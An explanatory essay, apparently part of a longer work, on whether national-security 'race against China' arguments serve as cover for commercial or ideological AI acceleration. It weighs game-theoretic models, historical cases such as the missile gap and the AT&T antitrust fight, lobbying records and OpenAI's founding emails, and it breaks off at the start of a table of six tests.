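# National-security race arguments as cover for AI acceleration, and how motives are told apart

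## What is the race argument, and when is it a cover for something else?

The race argument is the claim that a rival state's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) makes it dangerous for a country to slow, regulate or share its own. In American politics the rival is nearly always China. Members of both parties, defence officials and technology executives have used the argument since about 2017, often to oppose a rule or ask for public money. By September 2026 President Donald Trump had shortened it to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that line as one sign that a racing narrative has taken hold in the United States.

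Critics answer that many of these people would press for the same speed if China had no AI industry. Fast development brings revenue, contracts and investment, and some people think technical progress is good in itself. If the critics are right, the race argument is a cover, meaning that it is not the speaker's actual reason for wanting speed. People often confuse this charge with a separate one, that the argument is mistaken.

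### How the argument runs

In its usual form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival is racing to build or spread powerful AI.
2. Coming second would be dangerous.
3. A given measure (a safety rule, a state law, a pause) would cost the country its lead.
4. So the measure must go.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if losing the lead would do more harm than the measure would prevent. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made that comparison when he ordered AI into a range of military systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the fit between what a system does and what people intend. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* also quotes a trade association leader who called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation "important in the race against China",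 but who made no such comparison in the quoted remark.

People who share the premises about China can therefore disagree on policy. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes Trump and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as agreeing that the United States must stay ahead of China. Trump concludes that the country must not slow down, while Amodei wants the pace managed so that safety work can keep up. A scholar of international relations and technology, writing in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), calls a Chinese lead an "alarming setback" but still argues for regulation, partly on the grounds that slower American progress would slow China's too.

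Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument in more detail in *Against racing to AGI*, in order to reject it. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In their reconstruction, advocates of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon and that sole control of it would give a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination. Advocates also assume that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be.

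The model behind these assumptions is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. A country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Yet both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

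The result depends on how the outcomes are ranked. If racing carries a serious chance that the AI escapes its makers' control, or that a frightened rival attacks before it falls behind, then racing alone may be worth less than 3, in which case it is no longer the best reply to a rival who holds back. It can still be the best reply to a rival who is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but they think such certainty is implausible, and they add that a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. A government that races because it expects its rival to race may therefore cause the rival to do so.

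The premise that regulation slows AI development can also be challenged. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, notes that Beijing regulates its AI industry more heavily than most governments do. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he infers that sensible guardrails would not slow the United States down. That may be too quick, since some rules cause more delay than others. But advocates of the race argument should still have to show that each measure they oppose would threaten the lead.

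### Two races under one name

People use the word "race" for two different contests. One is a race to AGI, with a finish line and perhaps a permanent winner. The other is a race to get other countries to build on American chips, models and standards rather than Chinese ones.

The AGI version of the race argument shaped policy under President Joe Biden, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Officials came to believe AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips. Under Trump, the second version gained ground. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". This second version supports selling chips to China, which the AGI version opposes.

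The two versions also differ in how much risk they can justify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count the contest over diffusion as a race, because it has no end point ("there is no GDP race") and the country that falls behind can catch up. Losing markets and influence over standards is a real loss, but it hardly justifies the risks that someone might accept to avoid permanent subjugation. Yet people can easily defend one version by citing the stakes of the other. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", while Krishnan, in the same administration, dismisses the prospect of AGI any time soon.

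### From China's plan to Trump's slogan

Transformer dates American fear of losing the AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That November, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told a security summit that China would catch up by 2020 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. His speech opens the timeline in the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*.

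In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated two days after Schmidt spoke, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They granted that the rhetoric reflected something real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced large ambitions. They worried about the effects of the framing, whoever used it and for whatever reason, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation. Eight years later, a collection of essays from a Cambridge project repeated the warning that the race framing could be self-fulfilling, according to a summary in Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

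Washington meanwhile built institutions around the framing. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt. In its final report in 2021, the commission called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and senators began a series of hearings on AI in 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked hostility between nations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the resulting bipartisan consensus that regulation must not hold the country back against China.

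In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan opens with the claim that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. By September 2026 some heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

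Over these nine years, people used the race argument to defend higher military spending, limits on chip sales and the removal of safety rules. Critics suspect the argument partly because it can support so many policies, but that is weak evidence about any particular speaker's motives.

### When the argument is a cover

The race argument is a cover for a speaker who would want the same speed even if China verifiably stopped its advanced AI work tomorrow. If the speaker would then accept a slower pace or a stricter rule, the argument was a real reason for their position. The answer can vary by policy. An executive might support chip controls only because of China but want looser copyright rules regardless. Nobody can test this directly, so any verdict has to rely on indirect evidence, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of advocate.

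A sincere advocate believes the race argument and holds a position that depends on it. The Biden officials behind the chip controls seem to fit this description. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found them "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning, so they went at least as far in private as in public, although a background briefing for reporters is only partly private. Their policy also made little sense without a rival, since there is no need to keep chips from a country that is not competing.

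A strategic advocate uses the argument because it persuades. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer, citing a New Yorker report, says one official later concluded that the story was "a sales pitch". This is one official's inference, reported second-hand, and Altman may have believed a false rumour. But if the official was right, the case fits the definition, because OpenAI would have wanted the billions anyway.

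Mixed motives are probably more common than pure ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and that, according to Transformer, now manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gains from the build-out whatever China does. But someone who believed the forecast would also put money behind it, so the investments are consistent with both concern for security and a desire for profit.

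Motivated belief is harder to identify. The speaker honestly holds the view, but adopted or kept it partly because it serves their interests. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 while courting the Chinese government. In 2018, before a Senate angry about his company's handling of personal data, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology firms. His notes for a hearing that April, captured by a press photographer and reproduced by the AI Now Institute, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". His public position on China changed as his company's interests changed. Motivated belief would look like this from outside, but so would a deliberate tactic, or a change of mind based on something he learned in those two years. The counterfactual does not cleanly separate these explanations, because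 a motivated believer who could no longer cite China might adopt another reason just as sincerely.

A speaker's motives don't settle whether the race argument is sound. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the defence contractor Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He had contracts to win, but his claim can still be checked against spending figures. Likewise, Biden's officials may have been sincere and still have misread China's aims, which remain in dispute.

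People who use the race argument as a cover can also have different motives. Commercial acceleration means seeking speed for revenue, contracts, investment or a lead over business competitors. Ideological acceleration means seeking speed because one considers faster technical progress, or less government, good in itself. A company seeking profit should welcome subsidies, and perhaps also a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, while someone who wants less government should reject both. Many people have both motives. Marc Andreessen, who named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation, runs a venture capital firm that invests in technology.

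### Who makes the charge, and who rejects it

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, has made this accusation since 2019. In 2023 it accused industry interests of "cynically" using the race argument to oppose antitrust and privacy law and to win public support for large-scale AI. Its strongest example is a letter of September 2021 in which twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. The institute's timeline of race rhetoric from 2017 to 2023 shows how widely the argument spread, but it is weaker evidence of cover because it includes the heads of the FBI and the CIA, who had no AI products to sell, alongside executives and lobbyists.

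By 2025, AI Now Institute researchers were calling the race a "double-edged sword" for companies. It had begun to bring them subsidies and investment as well as relief from rules, but export controls had shut chip sellers such as Nvidia out of a huge market. The race argument cannot be only an industry device if it costs some of its supposed beneficiaries so much.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-author of the 2018 warning, has since gone further. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls the narrative of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", notes that many of its promoters stand to gain from it, and says that the race to AGI that does exist is among mostly American companies. Ferguson, a commentator cited in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), argues instead that the rivalry with China largely explains the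 unregulated contest among American firms. The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, concedes that some advocates are "true believers". It also discloses that the publication's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which financed two of the institutions that shaped Biden's China policy. Less cautious critics do not concede that any advocates are sincere. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" and points to polls in which Americans distrust AI. Such polls may show that the industry needs a justification, but they cannot show that it disbelieves the one it gives.

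Doug Kelly, who heads the Meta-funded American Edge Project, has accused the critics in return. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for Global Times, a state newspaper, also reject the claim that the race argument is a cover. They think the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to contain China. On this view, which Beijing has its own reasons to favour, the rivalry is the real motive and the dispute over safety is superficial.

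## What did records opened later show about earlier security claims?

A speaker's private reasons sometimes become public years later, when a government declassifies its files, a court releases emails or a former employee testifies. Such records can be better evidence than speeches of whether a security argument was cover for another motive, because the people who wrote them were mostly not addressing the public. Few of the records on AI are open yet, so this section begins with two older American cases.

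### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, and the columnist Joseph Alsop pressed the claim, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. The claim supported the case for higher defence spending, especially on missiles.

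Classified estimates from the time partly supported the claims of a missile gap. In 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in service by 1961 or 1962 if it built them as fast as it could. In early 1960 they expected 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961. American satellite photographs of much of the country then showed few launch sites. A National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September 1961, which the government declassified in the 1990s, put the number of Soviet launchers able to hit the United States at between 10 and 25. Later histories put it at about four.

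The missile gap did not exist, but the same files show that people who were not addressing the public had expected it. Air Force intelligence believed in it most firmly and dissented from the September 1961 estimate in favour of a higher number. Symington seems to have believed in it too, although some of his figures came from a vice-president of Convair, which built America's Atlas missile. President Eisenhower had doubts, partly because of spy-plane photographs he could not discuss in public.

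The records do not show why people believed in the missile gap. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected the most Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy expected the fewest. The Air Force would also operate most of the new American missiles, so its forecast looks like motivated belief, but the difference could also be honest disagreement over thin evidence. Historians still argue about whether Kennedy believed in the gap by the end of his campaign, when he had received intelligence briefings. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap.

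### The Pentagon's plea for AT&T

In 1981 Caspar Weinberger, the new defence secretary, told senators that the country's strategic forces depended on AT&T's telephone network and that it had to stay in one piece. His department asked the Justice Department to drop a 1974 antitrust suit that sought to break up the company. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, refused and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later. The settlement required those companies to keep a central point of contact for national security and emergencies, which met at least part of the Pentagon's concern without preserving the monopoly.

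The most revealing record comes from an earlier suit against AT&T. In 1953 another defence secretary, Charles Wilson, asked the Justice Department to go easy on the company for the sake of its defence work, and a 1956 settlement left it intact. A House antitrust subcommittee later obtained the correspondence and reported in 1959 that AT&T had drafted the material behind Wilson's letter. The evidence for 1981 is less direct. Histories of the break-up, such as Steve Coll's *The Deal of the Century* (1986), describe AT&T lobbying the Reagan cabinet to end the case, with the Pentagon's support.

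The 1953 papers prove that AT&T, while facing a lawsuit, wrote a security argument that the government then presented as its own, but not that anyone at the Pentagon disbelieved it. The military used AT&T's lines, and the company's engineers knew the network better than any official did. That gave officials an innocent reason to ask the company for a draft, and they could have sincerely believed the argument even though AT&T supplied it for profit.

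### Facebook and the American Edge Project

Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" that faced different rules, as Transformer recounts. His notes, which were photographed, included a line about a break-up, and they show that Facebook had the China argument ready for antitrust as well as for privacy. Witnesses routinely prepare answers, though, so the notes don't show that the argument was false.

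Facebook then paid another organisation to make the argument to the public. The American Edge Project, incorporated in late 2019, presented itself as a coalition of 24 groups and recruited former senators, governors and security officials from both parties. Its first advertisement, in August 2020, said technology was keeping America connected and mentioned no policy. In June 2021, as the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills, the project published a list of five ways the bills would let China win. An advertisement that August showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, with the warning that the bills "will strengthen our adversaries".

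The main record is the project's Form 990, the annual return that American non-profits file with the tax authorities. Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*, a watchdog report, found that the form listed a single donation of $4 million between December 2019 and October 2020. In May 2020 a Facebook spokesperson had told the Washington Post that the company was contributing. The watchdog infers that Facebook was the sole funder, which is right for those months if the company's money had arrived by October. Later figures show more clearly how much the project depended on the company. According to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, tax records and reporting by CNBC show that Meta gave $38 million over the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The source of a further $47.5 million received during 2021–22 is not public, because groups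 of this legal type may keep their donors anonymous.

The tax return also lists grants of between $7,500 and $25,000 to eight of the coalition's own members. The Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, got the most, and in October 2020 published a 21-page paper arguing that the United States would lose its economic and military lead if its technology sector faltered. The paper disclosed the funding on its last page. The Financial Services Innovation Coalition, which received $7,500, later asked Congress not to bring four of the antitrust bills to a vote without serious changes. Tech Transparency Project found that at least 12 of the coalition's 24 members had received money from Facebook or from the group it funded.

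Advertising cost far more than the grants. The watchdog tracked over $5.4 million in advertising by December 2021, including close to $3 million on television and $935,000 on sponsoring political newsletters read by congressional staff. The watchdog calculated these sums from advertising data and newsletter prices, so they are less certain than the figures in the tax return. The project also commissioned five opinion polls. In one, 81 per cent of voters thought it dangerous for the country to fall behind in technology, and members of the project's advisory board quoted the result in an opinion article. An outside poll from 2021 found that 59 per cent of respondents supported breaking up large technology companies. Voters can hold both views, but the project publicised only the first.

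Meanwhile Facebook was running advertisements under its own name that welcomed new internet rules on privacy, elections and moving data between platforms. The advertisements left out antitrust, which Congress was debating.

This evidence proves that Facebook, which had much to lose from the bills, paid for a large part, and at first probably all, of a campaign that looked like the work of a broad coalition. It is weaker evidence of what Facebook believed. The security theme was older than the bills. The Lexington paper appeared eight months before the committee voted, and several grant recipients had promoted a national security advertisement that autumn. A company that sincerely thought the bills would help China might have bought the same campaign. It might also have had a respectable reason to leave its name off, since Facebook was unpopular by then and the message would have been better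 received without it.

In 2024 the project turned to AI. According to Transformer, it spent $150,000 to $190,000 between February and June on more than 150 Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, which 6 to 7.5 million people saw. One advertisement called such regulation "pro-China legislation". A template letter for voters to send their representatives cited China's lead in AI patent filings. The advertisements did not name the bills they opposed, so nobody could check whether those bills would make the United States lose its lead. Doug Kelly, the project's chief executive, replied that China has a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that his group was informing people about the threat. Meta did not respond to a request for comment.

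The same organisation has cited the same rival to argue against both antitrust bills and AI rules, which have little in common except that Meta opposed them. This pattern would be expected if the organisation chose its targets to suit its funder's interests, though a sincere advocate could also see both kinds of law as a threat to American technology.

### Wynn-Williams's testimony about Meta in China

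In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that executives had undermined national security to win favour with Beijing and build an $18 billion business in China. She claimed that the company had briefed China on American AI efforts and, under pressure from Beijing, deleted the account of a Chinese dissident living in the United States (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*). She also said that executives had lied about these dealings to Congress, shareholders and their own staff.

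Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said Zuckerberg's interest in offering services in China had been public for more than a decade and that "we do not operate our services in China today". The last statement is compatible with much of what she alleged, which concerned the company's conduct years earlier. Her account also calls for some caution, because Facebook fired her in 2017 and she had just published a best-selling book about the company, which Meta had tried to stop her from promoting.

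If Wynn-Williams is right, Facebook's leaders were helping China with a technology that Zuckerberg would soon tell senators America had to lead in. People who feared Chinese AI would hardly have done that. But she left in 2017 and he testified in 2018, so her first-hand knowledge ends before his warning. Facebook might have come to see Chinese firms as a danger, or felt free to say so, only after it gave up on the Chinese market. Wynn-Williams herself told senators that the country was in "a high-stakes AI arms race against China", and used this as a reason to hold Meta to account.

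### What Altman told intelligence officials

In private meetings that began in the summer of 2017, Sam Altman reportedly cited a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to argue for government money. The public learned of this in April 2026 from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people.

The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. When officials pressed Altman for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings, and after one he promised to send an official evidence but never did. Altman replied that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. thezvi dismisses the reply and concludes that OpenAI was seeking public money under false pretences.

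Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. The claim is therefore probably false, but this does not show that Altman knew it was. Press coverage has sometimes gone further than the reporting. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, writes that one official decided Altman "had made it all up", but the official's quoted remark about a "sales pitch" is a weaker accusation.

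A rumour could also have grown from real news, since China published its national AI plan in July 2017. The plan was broad and named agriculture, manufacturing and surveillance among the uses of AI, so calling it an "AGI Manhattan Project" would be a gross exaggeration. Altman could have been exaggerating that news, repeating gossip or inventing a threat. His failure to send the promised evidence is consistent with all three, though someone with a good source would have had every reason to send it.

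Altman had suggested a Manhattan Project for AI two years before he told officials that China had one. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up incubator which Altman then ran, should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". The email did not mention China.

### The countries plan

The New Yorker article also describes a scheme that OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". In 2017 Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an international AI arms race. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, reportedly proposed instead that the company enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Hedley recalled the reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

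Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would fund OpenAI for fear that a rival would, and Clark added that refusing would then be "kind of dangerous". OpenAI would have helped to create the rivalry and charged both sides for it, whereas a company making the usual race argument points to a rivalry that already exists.

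OpenAI disputes the account. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, it told the reporters that this description of the discussions was "ridiculous" and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks for encouraging nations to cooperate. Brockman says he was not serious. In an interview in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz recalled another defence, that the company had talked about giving the technology to these countries, not selling it.

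The evidence against these denials is stronger than the evidence about Altman's meetings with intelligence officials. Several participants spoke to the reporters, two of them under their own names, and the reporters had documents from the time. By their account, executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked of quitting, which is hard to reconcile with a passing joke. But Brockman rejected Hedley's proposals, Clark now leads policy at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and the documents are not public. When the reporters discussed their article with the law professor Kate Klonick on a podcast of the legal site Lawfare, the plan came up among the article's national security concerns (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*).

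If both stories are true, Altman was warning American officials about a Chinese AGI programme in the same year that his colleagues were considering whether to let China bid for OpenAI's technology. This casts some doubt on the warning, because anyone who thought a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe should have rejected the idea quickly. But it is weak evidence about Altman's own motives, because Brockman proposed the plan, founders of one company can disagree, and the surviving accounts do not establish how far Altman backed it. Hedley says the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of war between great powers, but Hedley is a critic inferring what Altman thought.

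### Whom OpenAI's founders feared first

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made a much fuller record public. He helped found the company in 2015, left its board in 2018, started a competitor in 2023 and then sued. The court exhibits contain dozens of emails among the founders, which the LessWrong user habryka gathered in *OpenAI email archives*. OpenAI (2024) also published a selection to support its side of the case. The emails, which the founders didn't write for the public, show which rival they had in mind when they wanted to move fast.

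That rival was Google, which had bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Altman began the correspondence in May 2015 by saying he doubted that humanity could be stopped from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is the race argument with a company in place of the rival state. In November Musk urged his partners to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

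Musk's fear of DeepMind soon became personal. In a February 2016 discussion of pay, he wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and warned against its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman had asked how much OpenAI should offer new researchers, and Musk said to offer more because otherwise DeepMind would beat OpenAI. His fear therefore influenced his advice on pay, which makes it more credible than a fear voiced only in speeches.

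China first appears in the published emails in July 2017, when the founders had already begun to reconsider OpenAI's non-profit form. On 12 July Ilya Sutskever, another founder, sent a memo that compared their hardware with Google's and said they needed far more computing power and large amounts of capital. On 13 July Brockman reported that he, Sutskever and Musk had discussed whether a non-profit was still the right structure. On 21 July Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's new AI plan. He wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and added, "Maybe another reason to change course."

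The word "another" matters because the founders had reasons to change course before China came up. Musk's worry was that China would steal OpenAI's work, which a faster pace would not prevent. Brockman replied "100% agreed" and outlined a path from research non-profit to a business in AI research and hardware, starting in 2018, and then to a "Government project (when: ??)". That third stage fits the report that Altman was asking officials for money the same summer. It also suggests that the founders discussed government involvement among themselves as a plan, and didn't only bring it up to persuade officials.

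By September the founders were fighting over who would control the new company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They also told Musk that his own terms would give him "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* puts that passage at the centre of the dispute. The letter does not mention the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

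The emails from OpenAI's founding strongly suggest that the founders would have raced to build AGI even if China had given up AI in 2015, because they also wanted to beat Google. They already wanted to build AGI quickly and secure large sums for it before they first mentioned China in the published correspondence. Some of their later statements about China may still have been sincere, since China's ambitions grew clearer after 2017 and people can acquire a second fear without giving up the first. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman's comparisons with the original Manhattan Project always needed an enemy, which was China when he talked about national security and Google when he talked about business. Altman may have been changing his pitch to suit his audience, or simply describing two different competitors accurately.

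A commenter under *OpenAI email archives* suspects that even Musk's fear of Google came from wanting to build the most important technology himself, and that he would have found fault with whoever was ahead. The founders had similar doubts about one another. In the September letter, Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked with Altman for almost two years, told him that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

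This record is incomplete because lawyers for two hostile parties chose the exhibits, and a long redaction follows Brockman's three stages in the email about China. Some early messages were also attempts to recruit Musk, so Altman had reason to stress a rival that Musk already disliked. OpenAI introduced its selection by arguing that Musk should compete in the market and not in court because "It is critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI," although the lawsuit was between two American companies.

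### How far to trust each kind of record

The records in these cases differ in how hard they are to fake and how much they reveal about what people believed. They rank roughly as follows, from most to least reliable.

| Record | Example | Good evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official filing | American Edge's tax return | Amounts, dates and recipients | Gives no reasons and may omit donors |
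| Document from the time | The founders' emails | What people told one another before the dispute | Someone chooses which documents to release |
| Testimony under legal penalty | Wynn-Williams in the Senate | What a named witness is willing to be held to | Memory, and the witness's own interests |
| Named recollection | Hedley and Clark on the countries plan | What was meant in a meeting | Hindsight, and later quarrels or employers |
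| Anonymous source | The official's "sales pitch" remark | A lead that others can check | Readers cannot judge the source's interests |

These records rank differently when the question is motive. A tax return is very hard to dispute but shows almost nothing about what anyone believed. An email to a colleague is easier to misread but can contain the reason itself, which is why the OpenAI correspondence is the most useful record here. An anonymous source may have heard the speaker admit everything, but readers cannot check this. Several weak records can support one another if they are independent. Ten press articles that all repeat the same New Yorker passage are not independent, so they provide no more evidence than one.

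The exposed cases also don't show how common cover is, because records tend to come out when someone suspects a deception, files a lawsuit or falls out with an employer. Journalists have little reason to publish emails in which an executive says in private what he says in public. Suppose that 20 of 100 advocates use the race argument as cover, and that records come out for 10 of them but for only 4 of the 80 sincere advocates. More than two-thirds of the opened cases would then involve cover, although four-fifths of all the advocates were sincere. These numbers are invented, but some bias in this direction is likely. The missile gap is an exception, because the government declassified its estimates decades later as part of the historical record, and they showed a false alarm that many people had honestly believed.

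## Which evidence separates a sincere advocate from a strategic one?

Most people who use the race argument will never have their emails published, so others can judge their motives only by what they say and do in public. Their actions are usually stronger evidence than their words.

### Why a statement of concern proves little

An executive who fears China and an executive who only wants a subsidy can both tell senators that China is catching up, and neither loses anything by saying it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from it. In their model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not, such as how serious a threat is on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision-maker wants a response that matches the threat, while the adviser wants one that is larger by a fixed amount, called the bias.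 The adviser can say anything without penalty.

An unbiased adviser can simply report the number, but any bias makes exact reports unbelievable, because the decision-maker expects exaggeration and discounts for it, which leads the adviser to exaggerate more. A vague report can still be believable. Suppose every threat level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response it wants and the one it gets. If the adviser wants a response 0.1 higher than the decision-maker does, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the threat is below or above 0.3. The decision-maker then responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An adviser who knows the threat is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by lying. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the decision-maker can learn nothing from the adviser's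 words.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want nearly the same thing. A defence contractor and the Pentagon both want to avoid losing a war, so the contractor's warning may carry some information. A strategic advocate is a harder case than Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, because the speed such a person wants does not depend on the threat, so the warning would be the same whatever China was doing.

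### When an act proves more

An act is better evidence of a belief if someone without that belief would lose too much by imitating it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for a state's leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not war follows. Or they can tie their hands by making a public threat, so that voters will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, because a leader who did not intend to act would not accept the expense or the punishment.

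Politicians seem to read such signals roughly as the theory predicts. In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the members judged a state to be. But the members differed in how credible they found the signals, and the difference followed their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. People who judge the motives of AI executives are probably also swayed by their general outlook.

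*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies costly signals to AI. Its examples of tied hands include a public commitment to test AI models, and its examples of sunk costs include a large investment in testing facilities. It adds two types from the work of the political scientist Kai Quek. Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a country agrees to continuing checks on the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back, as a company might after investing in models that are easier to interpret. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which all four types could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs worked when they were low.

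In one of its three case studies, on companies that release large language models, the brief treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something comparable as a costly signal of restraint. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly rebuked her for the comparison, so making it carried some personal risk. Several of the people behind the 2022 chip controls had also worked at the centre, according to Transformer.

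CSET was mainly interested in how governments and companies can make their intentions clear to one another. Judging an advocate's motives is harder, because even a large sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere advocate would make it and a strategic one would not. Meta gave the American Edge Project $38 million, but a company that only wanted to stop antitrust bills would have had good reason to spend that much. A chip company that asked for limits on its own sales to China would be giving much better evidence. An executive could also commit in writing to accepting a binding slowdown if China verifiably accepted one, but that promise would be weak evidence if the executive was sure that China never would.

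### The six tests

Six tests cover most of the public evidence about motives.

| Test | Question | A sincere advocate would probably | A strategic advocate would probably |
|---|---|---|---|
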